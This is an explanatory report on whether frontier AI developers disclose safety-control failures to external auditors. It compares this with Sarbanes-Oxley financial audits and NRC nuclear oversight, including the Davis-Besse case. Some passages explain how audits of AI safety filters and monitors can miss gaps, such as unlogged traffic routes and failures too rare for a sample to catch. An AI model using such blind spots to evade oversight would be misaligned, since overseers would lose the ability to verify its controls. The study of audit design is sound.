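# Disclosure of safety-control failures by AI developers to external auditors

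## What a control failure is and what an audit does with it

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, rely on safety controls to keep those models from causing harm, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that track what a model does. When a control fails, the developer's staff are usually the first who could notice, and whether anyone outside the company finds out depends largely on what they do next.

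In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised, in a voluntary accord with the White House, to have an independent external auditor assess whether their controls work, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. An external auditor can observe only part of a company directly and has to rely on the company's account for the rest. Can such checks work if they depend on companies disclosing their own failures and on audits of a single moment, while no binding outside standard defines a failure? Financial auditors have precise terms for this problem, and writers on AI policy now borrow some of them.

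### Failures of design and failures of operation

A control is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent or detect a specified harm. For example, a developer might run a filter that should screen all traffic to one of its models and block requests for help with biological weapons. This objective specifies which traffic to screen and which requests to block, and the filter can fall short on either.

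In the United States, auditors of listed companies test controls under *AS 2201* (2007), the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing internal control over financial reporting. They test a control's design by asking whether it would achieve its objective if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. They test its operation by checking whether it runs as designed and whether the person who runs it has that competence and authority. An older PCAOB text, *Communications About Control Deficiencies in an Audit of Financial Statements*, distinguishes between a design that fails because the control is missing and one that fails because the control would miss its objective even if it worked as designed.

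Suppose the developer's engineers connect the filter to the public interface but forget a second route that business customers use. The control is missing on that route, and running the filter carefully elsewhere won't fix that. If the filter covers both routes, but an engineer switches it off to investigate a slowdown and forgets to switch it back on, the design was sound but the operation failed. Real cases are harder to classify. A filter that lets requests through whenever it times out might be broken, or the engineers might have built it that way to keep the service up, and an auditor can tell which only from the written design.

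Auditors call a single lapse in a control a deviation or an exception, and a shortcoming in the control itself a deficiency (certification bodies prefer "nonconformity"). Under the PCAOB standard, a control can count as effective despite some deviations, because internal control gives reasonable, not absolute, assurance. The North Carolina State Treasurer's list of example deficiencies includes a deviation rate higher than the auditor expected. Tolerating some deviations suits bookkeeping, where a few unsigned invoices in a thousand rarely change the accounts, but it suits the filter less well, because a single answered request could cause the harm the filter is meant to prevent.

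What counts as a failure also depends on who writes the control objective. In financial reporting, management tailors control objectives to its own company, but within a recognised control framework that it did not write and that the auditor must also use. A frontier AI developer typically works from a safety framework, its own published policy on which risks it tracks and which controls it will apply. If the company narrows the objective from "all traffic" to "public traffic", the unfiltered business route no longer counts as a failure, and an auditor who checks only against the company's text has no grounds to object.

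### From detection to re-audit

The cycle begins when somebody notices the failure, who may be an engineer reading logs, the internal audit team, or the external auditor. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as a function that gives independent assurance about a company's controls and reports directly to its board. The external auditor has four kinds of test, which the PCAOB ranks from least to most by the evidence they ordinarily yield: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. Asking alone cannot support a conclusion that a control is effective. To re-perform the filter, the auditor would send it forbidden requests and see whether it blocks them.

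Auditors also do walkthroughs, in which they follow one transaction from its origin to the company's books and question staff at each important step. This gives them a good chance of finding that a necessary control is missing. But an auditor who follows one request through the public route will learn of the business route only if someone mentions it, either unprompted or in answer to a question. Auditors also have to search only for material weaknesses, the most serious class of deficiency, in which a material misstatement of the accounts could well go undetected.

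The auditor then grades the deficiency by asking whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a misstatement, and how large that misstatement could be. The grade does not depend on whether a misstatement has occurred. Several small deficiencies can add up to a material weakness if they affect the same account, and a second control can reduce the severity if it is precise enough to catch what the first one misses. By the same reasoning, a month without the filter is serious even if nobody asked for anything dangerous in that month, and a monitor that reviews conversations afterwards reduces the severity only if it would have caught the dangerous ones. The measure of size does not carry over, because accountants can count the money exposed to a deficiency, while AI developers have no agreed unit for the harm that an unscreened request might do.

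The company then has to decide whom to tell. An auditor can respond by changing its tests and conclusion, usually in confidence. The board can order a fix and replace the managers responsible. A regulator with the legal power to do so can compel the fix or punish the company, and the public can switch to a competitor or press for new rules. Telling one of these groups does not count as telling the others. A company might tell its auditor everything without informing its customers, or publish a statement too general for an auditor to test.

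There are decent reasons to tell some people more than others about a control failure. Announcing that the business route has no filter invites people to misuse it if engineers have not yet closed the gap. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential. They propose giving the full audit report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to outsiders. Outsiders would then have to trust whoever decided what to leave out.

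Root-cause analysis is the work of finding out why the control failed and why nobody noticed sooner. If the engineer who switched off the filter forgot to turn it back on, an automatic alarm may be enough. If no one was responsible for checking that the filter was on, other controls probably have the same gap. Remediation means correcting both the failure and its cause, but companies are tempted to correct only the failure, because that is quicker and easier to show.

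PCAOB's *AS 6115* is the American accounting standard for an outside check of a repaired control, or re-audit. Management must accept responsibility for its controls, evaluate the repaired control against the same criteria as before, assert in writing that it now works, and support the assertion with evidence. If there isn't enough evidence, the auditor cannot complete the engagement. The auditor tests both design and operation again, since a good design doesn't show that the control ran. How long this takes depends on how often the control operates. A daily reconciliation produces evidence quickly, whereas controls over closing the books typically have to wait for the end of a reporting period. Similarly, an auditor could quickly re-test a filter that acts on every request, but would have to wait for a new model to re-test a rule that a committee must approve each one.

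The procedure has limits that also matter outside accounting. It is voluntary, so a company can leave the question to its next annual audit. The auditor's opinion covers only the named weakness, not the company's controls as a whole. The procedure is probably unsuitable for a weakness that runs through the whole organisation, such as a management culture that does not take controls seriously, because nobody can list all the objectives that such a weakness defeats.

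The audit cycle ends with the auditor's overall conclusion. If even one material weakness exists on the date of the assessment, the auditor cannot call the company's internal control effective. If the company has restricted what the auditor may examine, the PCAOB standard requires the auditor either to withdraw or to disclaim an opinion, which means formally stating that the auditor gives none.

### What a single date and a sample can miss

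A point-in-time audit supports a conclusion about the controls as they stood on one date, while a period audit supports a conclusion that they operated throughout a stated period, usually based on sampling. The methods overlap because a point-in-time audit can also require testing over a period. For example, an opinion under *AS 2201* applies to the company's year-end, but the auditor still has to test controls over a sufficient period before that date.

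The date matters most when a company repairs a control shortly before it. If the new control has run long enough for the auditor to test it, the auditor can give an opinion on internal control without testing the one it replaced. An auditor could therefore reach a clean conclusion as of 31 December even if the filter had been off from March to September. A period audit of the same year ought to catch a gap of that length.

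Shorter or narrower gaps are harder to detect by sampling. Suppose the filter fails on a share *p* of traffic and the auditor draws *n* requests at random from a very large number. The auditor misses the failure if the filter screened all *n* requests properly, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 3%, equivalent to a filter that was off for eleven days in a year of even traffic, the auditor misses the failure about 47% of the time with 25 requests and 16% of the time with 60. Getting the risk below 5% takes 99 requests.

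| Share of traffic that escapes the filter | 25 requests | 60 requests | 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 47% | 16% | about 0.01% |
| 1% | 78% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 74% |

Each cell gives the chance that the auditor misses the failure entirely, on the optimistic assumption that the auditor recognises a failed request on sight. These figures also show why, under the PCAOB standard, an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. One unscreened request proves that the filter has a gap, but a filter with a gap can still screen all sixty requests in a sample.

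An auditor with access to the logs can avoid the limits of small samples by having a program check every request in them, but this doesn't help with the forgotten business route. If requests on that route never enter the log from which the auditor draws, the failure rate in the sampled population is zero, and the probability of finding no failures, (1 − 0)^*n*, is 1 for every sample size *n*. Comparing the log with an independent record, such as the bills sent to customers, might expose the discrepancy if such a record exists and covers the route, but otherwise the auditor has to rely on being told about it.

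Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", which grade audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and they could rule out materially significant deception only at the highest level. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the upper two levels not yet feasible and recommended the second as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. So for some time, even a good audit of a frontier developer will depend partly on the developer being candid.

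Audit conclusions also become less reliable with age. Because developers keep changing their models and the software around them, Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to come with conditions under which it lapses. Gomez and colleagues think the speed of this change depends on what the auditor examined. They expect assurance about a model's behaviour to become outdated fastest, as attackers invent new ways to get round its safeguards. Assurance about surrounding systems, such as logging and access control, should last longer, and assurance about governance longest. The filter falls into both of the first two categories. Its ability to recognise a dangerous request may change when a new trick circulates online, but whether all traffic passes through it should change only when engineers alter how traffic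 is routed. A periodic audit is better suited to checking the routing, provided that someone tells the auditor when it changes.

### Auditors, assessors and independence

An external auditor checks a company's claims against stated criteria and gives a conclusion. An external assessor investigates or tests without an agreed standard to judge against, and an embedded assessor does so from inside the company for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and staff. Most outside reviewers of AI developers are assessors. Gomez and colleagues give as examples METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and Apollo Research, which tests them for scheming and deception. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance extended to company-wide controls or to compliance with safety frameworks. The White House accord allows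 for either kind of reviewer, since it refers to an "external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

An assessor conducting an open-ended investigation is free to follow a hunch and may find the business route, which an auditor working through a list of criteria could miss because no criterion mentions it. But the results of such an investigation are hard to use. When an assessor reports no serious problem, a reader cannot tell how much the assessor examined or what would have counted as serious, and when an assessor does report a problem, the company can reply that it never promised otherwise. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and also evaluate its practices against relevant standards, but they concede that meaningful standards, and strong incentives to comply with them, have to exist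 first.

Either kind of reviewer can lack independence, depending on who has power over them. A company that selects its own reviewer can look for a lenient one. If it also pays the fee and can end the contract, a reviewer who grades a failure severely risks losing future income. If it controls publication, it can withhold a bad result or publish only the flattering parts. Brundage and colleagues report that assessments of AI developers based on non-public information are typically done under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments. They call for compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for work on ways of paying auditors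 that make them less dependent on the companies they check.

Independence also matters for the people who produce the evidence. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor may use tests that company staff ran, but should not use the work of people with a low degree of objectivity, however competent they are. A safety team that built the filter and then certified it would have trouble meeting that requirement, even though it may know the filter better than anyone else.

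Full independence reduces disclosure. Managers will say more to a reviewer who keeps confidences than to one who is free to publish, and an auditor whom the company sees as an adversary may never hear of the business route. Financial auditors have some protection against this, because a client that withholds part of its records loses the audit opinion it needs. An assessor who does not issue an opinion can only describe what the company withheld, and only if the contract allows it.

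## Financial reporting: the legal duty to tell the auditor

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes senior executives personally responsible for telling the company's financial auditor about the serious control failures they know of. Congress passed the act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. The duty covers only internal control over financial reporting, which the PCAOB defines as a process meant to give reasonable assurance that a company's accounts are reliable. A broken safety filter at a listed AI developer would normally fall outside it. Still, the system shows how much companies disclose when the law requires them to and they can't choose what counts as a failure.

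### What executives certify

Section 302 of the Act applies to companies that file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In every annual and quarterly report, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that they have reviewed the report, are responsible for the company's internal controls, and evaluated those controls within the previous 90 days.

They also certify what they have told the auditor. Under the U.S. Code, they must have disclosed all significant deficiencies to the auditor and to the audit committee, the board members who oversee the accounts. They must also have identified any material weaknesses for the auditor and disclosed "any fraud, whether or not material" that involves management or other employees with a significant role in the controls. Even a small theft matters because the person who committed it may also run the control.

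Executives can only disclose what they know, and a chief executive who discourages bad news may know very little. The Act addresses this by requiring the officers to certify that they designed the controls so that others in the company bring them material information. An executive who deliberately avoided hearing about problems would have trouble certifying this honestly.

Under *AS 2201*, management must then give the auditor a letter stating that it has disclosed every deficiency it found in its own evaluation, including minor ones, and saying which it considers significant or material. The letter must also list any deficiencies from earlier audits that remain unresolved. If management refuses, the auditor has to withdraw from the audit or disclaim an opinion, and should reconsider how far to trust management's other statements. If management found a deficiency and left it out, it has made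 a false written statement and can't later claim that the auditor never asked.

### Misleading the auditor, and the penalties

Section 303 of the Act bars officers and directors from misleading or pressuring the auditor in order to make the accounts misleading. Under the SEC's implementing rule, *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003), the test is whether the person knew or should have known that the action, if successful, could make the accounts materially misleading. Carelessness can therefore be enough, and the attempt need not succeed. A separate SEC rule, in place since 1979, bars directors and officers from making materially false or misleading statements to an accountant and covers some omissions.

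The SEC's examples of pressure covered by the 2003 rule include offering the auditor a future job, supplying a misleading legal analysis, and threatening to cancel the audit contract because the auditor objects to the company's accounting. The rule also applies to outsiders acting under an executive's direction, such as a supplier who sends the auditor a false confirmation of a debt. Some commenters warned that outsiders would become afraid to talk to auditors. The SEC replied that it had pursued negligent confirmations for years and did not intend to punish honest and reasonable mistakes. It declined to extend the rule to people who mislead a company's internal auditors, because section 303 protects the independent audit.

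The criminal penalties apply to a separate certificate, which the chief executive and chief financial officer must sign under section 906. The U.S. Code sets a maximum penalty of a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an officer who signs it knowing that the report doesn't meet the requirements, and a $5 million fine and twenty years for one who does so wilfully. The certificate states that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances, but it doesn't mention the auditor. An executive who hid a weakness from the auditor might well escape these penalties if the accounts turned out to be right.

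Section 304 also applies only if the accounts were wrong. If misconduct leads a company to restate its accounts (publish a corrected version), the chief executive and finance chief must repay bonuses and profits from share sales for the twelve months after the original accounts came out. Auditors grade a control failure by the misstatement it could allow, but much of the punishment depends on whether a misstatement happened. A hidden failure that has done no visible damage is therefore less risky for an executive than its grade suggests.

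### Three grades of deficiency

*AS 2201* has three grades, and the grade determines who hears about a failure.

| Grade | Definition | Whom the company tells | Whom the auditor tells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control's design or operation does not let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time, in the normal course of their work | The auditor | Management, in writing; the audit committee learns that management has been told |
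| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee financial reporting | The auditor and the audit committee | The audit committee, in writing |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement of the annual or interim accounts will not be prevented or detected in time | The auditor, the audit committee and the public | Management and the audit committee, in writing; the public, through an adverse opinion |

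A "reasonable possibility" doesn't have to be more likely than not, and the auditor doesn't have to estimate a percentage. That leaves a lot to judgement. Investors generally learn of a material weakness but not of a significant deficiency, so management has an interest in arguing that a problem is only a significant deficiency.

The PCAOB standard limits that argument in three ways. It treats four findings as indicators of a material weakness: fraud of any size by senior management, a restatement to correct a material error, a material misstatement that the auditor found and the company's controls would have missed, and ineffective oversight by the audit committee. The auditor must also consider whether the deficiency would prevent prudent officials from having reasonable assurance about the company's records. If management leaves a material weakness out of its assessment, the auditor must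 describe the weakness and its omission in the audit report.

SEC rules require that the control framework used by a company and its auditor come from a body that followed due process, including wide circulation for public comment. Companies in the United States usually use the framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO).

Investors can still read too much into a clean opinion. Auditors need only search for material weaknesses, so the PCAOB tells them not to issue a report stating that they noted no lesser deficiencies. A company with a clean opinion may have several significant deficiencies that its audit committee knows about but its shareholders do not.

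### From an adverse opinion to a re-audit

The PCAOB's re-audit standard, *AS 6115*, gives the example of a company whose 50 subsidiaries failed to check their cash records against their bank statements. Each subsidiary has about three accounts. None is material individually, but the 150 or so are material in total, so the company has a material weakness.

Suppose this company's financial year ends on 31 December and an accountant at head office notices the problem in October 2026. The chief executive and finance chief must tell the auditor and the audit committee before they certify the third-quarter report in early November. They then have until the end of December to get the checks running. If the subsidiaries start monthly checks in November, the auditor will have at most two months' results to test, and may decide that this isn't enough.

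In that case the auditor must issue an adverse opinion on the company's controls, probably around the start of March 2027. In the report, the auditor has to define a material weakness, identify this one, and state whether it affected the opinion on the accounts. If the auditor confirmed the balances directly with the banks, the accounts could still be accurate, and the company would then receive a clean opinion on its accounts and an adverse one on its controls.

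Without a re-audit, investors would wait until early 2028 for the auditor's next opinion on those controls. The re-audit standard lets the auditor report sooner on the one weakness. Management picks a date after its last annual assessment, say 31 March 2027, and asserts that the weakness no longer exists. By then the subsidiaries should have completed about 450 checks since the new year. The auditor could test the head-office controls and a few subsidiaries directly, re-test some of the work that competent and objective company staff did at other subsidiaries, and review the staff's results for the rest. The PCAOB allows this much reliance on others because checking a bank balance takes little judgement and is hard for managers to interfere with. If the company had only one cash account, the auditor would have to do most of the testing.

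The auditor then concludes either that the material weakness still exists or that it no longer exists, and may not give a qualified opinion in between. Management may conclude that the weakness no longer exists because the problem has become less severe, even if it isn't fully repaired. A few subsidiaries could still be skipping their checks, for example, leaving a significant deficiency that investors never hear about. The auditor's report must mention any other material weaknesses from the last annual assessment that the re-audit doesn't cover. A clean opinion on the company's controls overall would have to wait for the audit as of 31 December 2027.

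The PCAOB adopted this standard on 26 July 2005, as the magazine CFO reported, and the SEC approved it in its *Order Approving Proposed Auditing Standard No. 4* (2006). The PCAOB's board did not expect companies to use it heavily. William McDonough, then its chairman, said the standard would let companies offer investors added assurance that they had corrected a weakness, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Releases Internal Controls Standard*. Daniel Goelzer, another board member, called it a "narrowly drawn tool" and hoped companies would use it sparingly. Because the company decides whether to ask for a re-audit, it can wait until it expects a good result. Investors who see no re-audit can't tell whether the repair has failed or the company just didn't want to pay for the audit.

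### How many companies reported the weakness first

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, looked for evidence that companies were ignoring the Act's duties. They studied companies that had restated their accounts and whose original errors could be linked to weak controls. Only a minority had reported those weaknesses when they published the faulty accounts, and the proportion fell over the years. Companies that needed to raise outside capital were less likely to report their weaknesses, perhaps because bad news would have cost them more.

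A later study by the same researchers and a third colleague covered 659 companies that filed restatements between November 2004, when the reporting requirement took effect, and the end of 2010, according to Global Compliance News' *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (2015). Only 134 of them, about 20%, had reported material weaknesses to investors before announcing the restatement.

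The true share of weaknesses that listed companies fail to report could be higher or lower than four in five, because the sample includes only companies whose accounts were found to contain errors. It leaves out companies that reported and repaired a weakness before any error reached the accounts, and companies whose weakness stayed hidden because nobody discovered an error. Some of the 525 companies that gave no warning may also have been unaware of their weaknesses rather than hiding them. A weakness is much easier to recognise once the accounts have turned out to be wrong, and section 302 doesn't oblige executives to disclose what nobody has found.

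Auditors missed weaknesses as well. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compared 56 companies that reported material weaknesses for 2004 only in amended reports with 344 that reported them in their original reports. Amendments were more common among larger companies, clients of the four biggest accounting firms, and companies where non-audit work made up a larger share of the fees they paid their auditor. The fee result fits the worry that an auditor with other services to sell will avoid upsetting the client. But large companies are also more complicated to audit, and this kind of comparison can't fully separate the two explanations.

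The PCAOB, which Congress created in the same Act, inspects accounting firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors examine whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support the opinion, so they can catch an auditor who accepted management's word too easily. They are less likely to catch a weakness that management left out of both the records and what it told the auditor, because they work mainly from the auditor's files.

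### Whether companies that stay silent pay for it

Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, examined whether companies were penalized for failing to report weaknesses in their financial controls. Among companies that restated their accounts, they compared those that had reported weaknesses beforehand with those that acknowledged them only after announcing the restatement. They found no evidence that companies that reported late were more likely to face penalties, which ranged from private lawsuits to SEC sanctions. Penalties were more likely for the companies that had reported beforehand, although the evidence was weaker for SEC sanctions.

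The researchers' explanation is that a company that has reported a weakness can't plausibly claim later that it was unaware of the problem, while a company that said nothing still can. Alternatively, the companies that reported may have had more serious problems to begin with, and would have attracted more lawsuits whatever they had said. The study can't show how much of the difference comes from the disclosure itself, because the companies chose whether to report.

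If the pattern does reflect cause and effect, it is a serious problem for self-reporting. Suppose a weakness has a probability *q* of ending in a restatement. Let *R* be the immediate cost of reporting it, such as a fall in the share price, and let *P*ᵣ and *P*ₛ be the penalties after a restatement for a company that reported and for one that stayed silent. Reporting is cheaper only if

*R* + *qP*ᵣ < *qP*ₛ, or equivalently *R* < *q*(*P*ₛ − *P*ᵣ).

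If silent companies pay no more than those that reported, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and no company with a positive *R* saves money by reporting. Detecting more errors raises *q* but doesn't change this. For such a company to save money by reporting, the penalty for silence must exceed the penalty for a reported weakness, and by a wider margin if errors rarely come to light.

This calculation leaves out several reasons to report. The auditor may find the weakness anyway, and executives may take a signed certificate seriously because it is a personal legal statement. Reporting can also bring money and attention to a repair, which lowers *q*. But a company that wants only the repair can often make it without telling the auditor, and so avoid *R*.

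The researchers concluded that regulators should enforce the reporting rules more strictly, arguing that a false certification of controls is a misleading statement about a material fact. They conceded that this would be difficult because judging whether a process is effective takes so much discretion. A company accused of hiding a weakness can reply that it had, in good faith, graded the problem as a significant deficiency.

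### The cost objection and the exemption for smaller companies

Much of the argument about the Act concerns section 404, which has two main parts. Section 404(a) requires management to assess the company's controls as of the end of each financial year, according to the U.S. Code section *Management assessment of internal controls*. Section 404(b) requires the auditor to examine that assessment and report on it, a process called attestation. Companies pay for this extra work, and many have complained that it costs more than it is worth.

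In *The ineffectiveness of internal controls reporting* (2011), the legal scholar Larry Ribstein argued that if reports on internal controls usually fail to warn investors, it is fair to question whether they are worth the money. He pointed to the missing cash at MF Global, a brokerage that collapsed that year, and to other securities fraud suits in which executives and auditors had signed off on the controls. He also cited more systematic evidence from Rice and Weber, who found that most companies that restated their accounts had not reported their control weaknesses.

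Ribstein's evidence shows that control reports are a poor warning system. It is much less informative about prevention, because a sample of restatements excludes errors that companies avoided by fixing their controls before the auditor arrived. Supporters regard attestation as a critical protection for investors, according to Cooley's *SEC Amends ‘Accelerated Filer’ Definition to Exempt Low-Revenue Smaller Reporting Companies* (2020). They can also argue that managers have more reason to be honest about their controls if an auditor will test them. Rice and her colleagues started from much the same facts as Ribstein but wanted tougher enforcement.

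Congress and the SEC have largely accepted the cost objection for smaller companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2012) recounts that in April 2006 an SEC advisory committee recommended exemptions for small companies, but in May the SEC said that all public companies would eventually have to comply. That December, the SEC gave small companies more time. Congress later made the exemption permanent, and the U.S. Code now exempts smaller issuers and newly listed "emerging growth" companies from attestation. The Federal Register's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020) extended the exemption to certain companies with low revenue. The Federal Register's *Amendments to the Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2019) had proposed a revenue limit of $100 million a year.

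On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed going much further by requiring attestation only for "large accelerated filers" and raising the minimum public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) needed to become one from $700 million to $2 billion. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Significant Amendments to Filer Status and Disclosure Requirements* reports that the SEC expects the share of public companies in this category to fall from 35.4% to 19.2%. Attestation would fall by more than those figures imply, because some companies in the category below currently need it too.

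Supporters of the proposal can point out that it would affect only a small share of the market's value. Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026) reports the SEC's estimate that about 80% of public companies would qualify for lighter rules, but that the affected companies make up only 6.5% of total public float. Public float is a reasonable measure of what investors as a whole could lose, though it doesn't show how much someone with savings in one of the exempt companies could lose.

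Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* explains that management would still have to assess the controls itself each year. The proposal would also leave in place the section 302 duty to tell the auditor about serious deficiencies. But an exempt company's auditor would no longer have to test the controls thoroughly enough to give an opinion on them, and so would be less likely to notice that management had left something out. A company would need at least 60 months of public reporting before it could count as a large accelerated filer, so even one worth hundreds of billions of dollars could be exempt from attestation for its first five years on the stock market.

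## Nuclear power: reporting deadlines, resident inspectors and permission to restart

A listed company with a material weakness can keep trading while it fixes the problem, but the operator of an American nuclear reactor may have to stop. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, can order a dangerous plant to shut down. It also sets deadlines for reporting failures, some as short as an hour, and keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant. The NRC had all these powers while acid was eating through the steel lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, but it learned of the hole only after the plant's operator had found it by accident.

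### Deadlines of hours and of sixty days

Every plant operates under technical specifications, which set limits such as how much cooling water may leak before the reactor has to shut down. The operator needs the NRC's approval to change the specifications, so it has much less freedom to decide what counts as a failure than an AI developer that writes its own safety framework.

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.72, requires the operator to telephone the NRC about emergencies and certain other events. Another, 10 CFR 50.73, requires a written report, often on the same events. The deadlines are in the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* and *Licensee event report system*.

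| Deadline | Examples of what the operator must report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour, by telephone | It has declared an emergency, or has departed from its technical specifications under an exception in the rules |
| 4 hours, by telephone | It has begun a shutdown that its technical specifications require, or plans a news release about a safety or environmental matter |
| 8 hours, by telephone | The plant or one of its main safety barriers is in a seriously degraded condition, or a fault could have stopped safety systems from shutting down or cooling the reactor |
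| 60 days, in writing | Most of the above, and most breaches of the technical specifications |

After the first call, the operator must immediately report any worsening of conditions, the results of its own assessments, and any plant behaviour it does not understand.

In the written report, the operator must describe what happened, how staff discovered each failure, and what caused it, if known. It must assess the safety consequences, including whether other equipment could have done the same job. It must also describe its planned corrective actions and mention any similar events it knows of at the plant. This last requirement makes it harder to present a recurring failure as a one-off. The deadline was 30 days when Allison, Harper and colleagues (1998) wrote *Event Reporting Guidelines*, the NRC's guide to the rules. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent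 Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) later reduced the reporting of events with little or no safety significance.

Both rules generally cover only events from the previous three years. The 60 days run from the day the operator discovers the event, so an operator, like an executive under section 302, has nothing to report if it doesn't look for problems.

Both rules were still in force in July 2026. The telephone rule had not been amended since 2023, nor the written one since 2007. The NRC has analysed a proposal to change the non-emergency telephone reports, but the code did not yet include it. Plants licensed under Part 53, a newer set of rules, have a parallel duty under eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*.

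On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a much broader overhaul of licensing, safety oversight and siting. The overhaul includes 17 measures, according to Power Magazine, among them changes to emergency preparedness and quality assurance (the plant's own checks on its safety work). A separate proposal would change how operators report security events, according to ANS's *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules*.

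### Who checks the plant

Operators deal with most problems through a corrective action programme. Staff describe each problem in a condition report, and the company decides how serious it is, looks for the cause and assigns someone to fix it. A plant typically produces several thousand reports a year, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review of the Davis-Besse case by the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. NRC inspectors periodically examine a selection of the reports to see whether the programme works.

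Resident inspectors are NRC employees stationed at a plant. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the operator to give them office space and immediate, unfettered access to the site. They are the closest nuclear counterpart to the embedded assessors at OpenAI, but they work for a regulator that can shut down the plant. Operators pay for most of this oversight through industry fees, which covered about $546 million of the NRC's $626 million budget for 2004. But the NRC imposes the fees and assigns the inspectors, so an operator can't choose a lenient inspector.

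Since 2000 the NRC has graded each inspection finding by how much it reduces the plant's margin of safety. Green, the lowest grade, means very low safety significance, and the NRC can leave the operator to fix the problem without formal enforcement. A finding above Green brings a supplemental inspection in addition to the baseline inspections that every plant receives. The NRC also tracks performance indicators that operators report, such as the rate at which cooling water leaks. If leakage exceeds half the limit in the technical specifications, the plant moves from Green to White and inspectors check whether the operator has dealt with the root cause.

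The NRC can order a shutdown for the most serious problems, but by 2004 it had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once in 28 years, in 1987, after it discovered control-room staff asleep at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania.

Grading directs inspectors to the problems that look most dangerous. But if an inspector wrongly dismisses a problem at the start, nobody grades it or looks at it again.

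### What the operator said about its inspections

The reactor head at Davis-Besse, the lid of the vessel that holds the nuclear fuel, was made of carbon steel more than six inches thick, and 69 nozzles passed through it. The cooling water inside contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode carbon steel if it leaks. In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles, which in the worst case could make a nozzle break off. In August the NRC asked operators of similar reactors either to plan nozzle inspections by 31 December or to explain why it was safe to wait.

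Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to keep the plant running until it shut down for refuelling at the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant by the end of December, but on 4 December 2001 it agreed to let the plant run until 16 February. By then, operators had found cracked nozzles at every other plant from the same manufacturer. GAO could not tell whether the decision was reasonable, because the NRC had documented so little of its reasoning. The NRC's risk estimate was above the level it generally accepts, and GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low.

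The NRC had relied partly on what FirstEnergy told it about earlier inspections. It later set up a task force to review the agency's conduct. In its *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the task force compared FirstEnergy's submissions with the company's records and videotapes. These differed on how much acid workers had found on the head in 1998 and 2000, how much of the head they had been able to inspect, and what earlier nozzle inspections had shown. NRC staff remembered seeing still images of nozzles free of significant deposits, but they had not seen the footage of large deposits near the centre of the head, whose red and brown colour indicates corroding steel.

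FirstEnergy had partly disclosed the acid. In presentations in November 2001 and January 2002, it said that deposits would hide some nozzles from view. A former manager told the task force he had informed NRC staff that workers had not removed all the acid in 2000. But the presentations left out the amount and colour of the deposits, the details most likely to have alarmed the NRC.

Some people at the plant may have been misinformed themselves. In April 2000, a staff newsletter announced that workers had successfully cleaned the head. The plant's quality auditors praised the cleaning after reading a condition report, without looking at the head or the videotapes. However, several managers and engineers who worked on the presentations told the task force they had known that deposits remained.

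The plant shut down in mid-February 2002. On 5 March, a nozzle under repair tipped sideways as workers withdrew their machine. Solid steel should have held it in place, but acid had eaten a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches through the full thickness of the steel. Only a stainless-steel lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick was holding in the reactor's pressure, which it was not designed to do. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months, though it stressed that this was uncertain.

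The task force believed that accurate answers in autumn 2001 might have led the NRC to find the damage only a few months earlier. The corrosion had been going on for at least four years, and NRC inspectors had been on site throughout.

### What the resident inspectors missed

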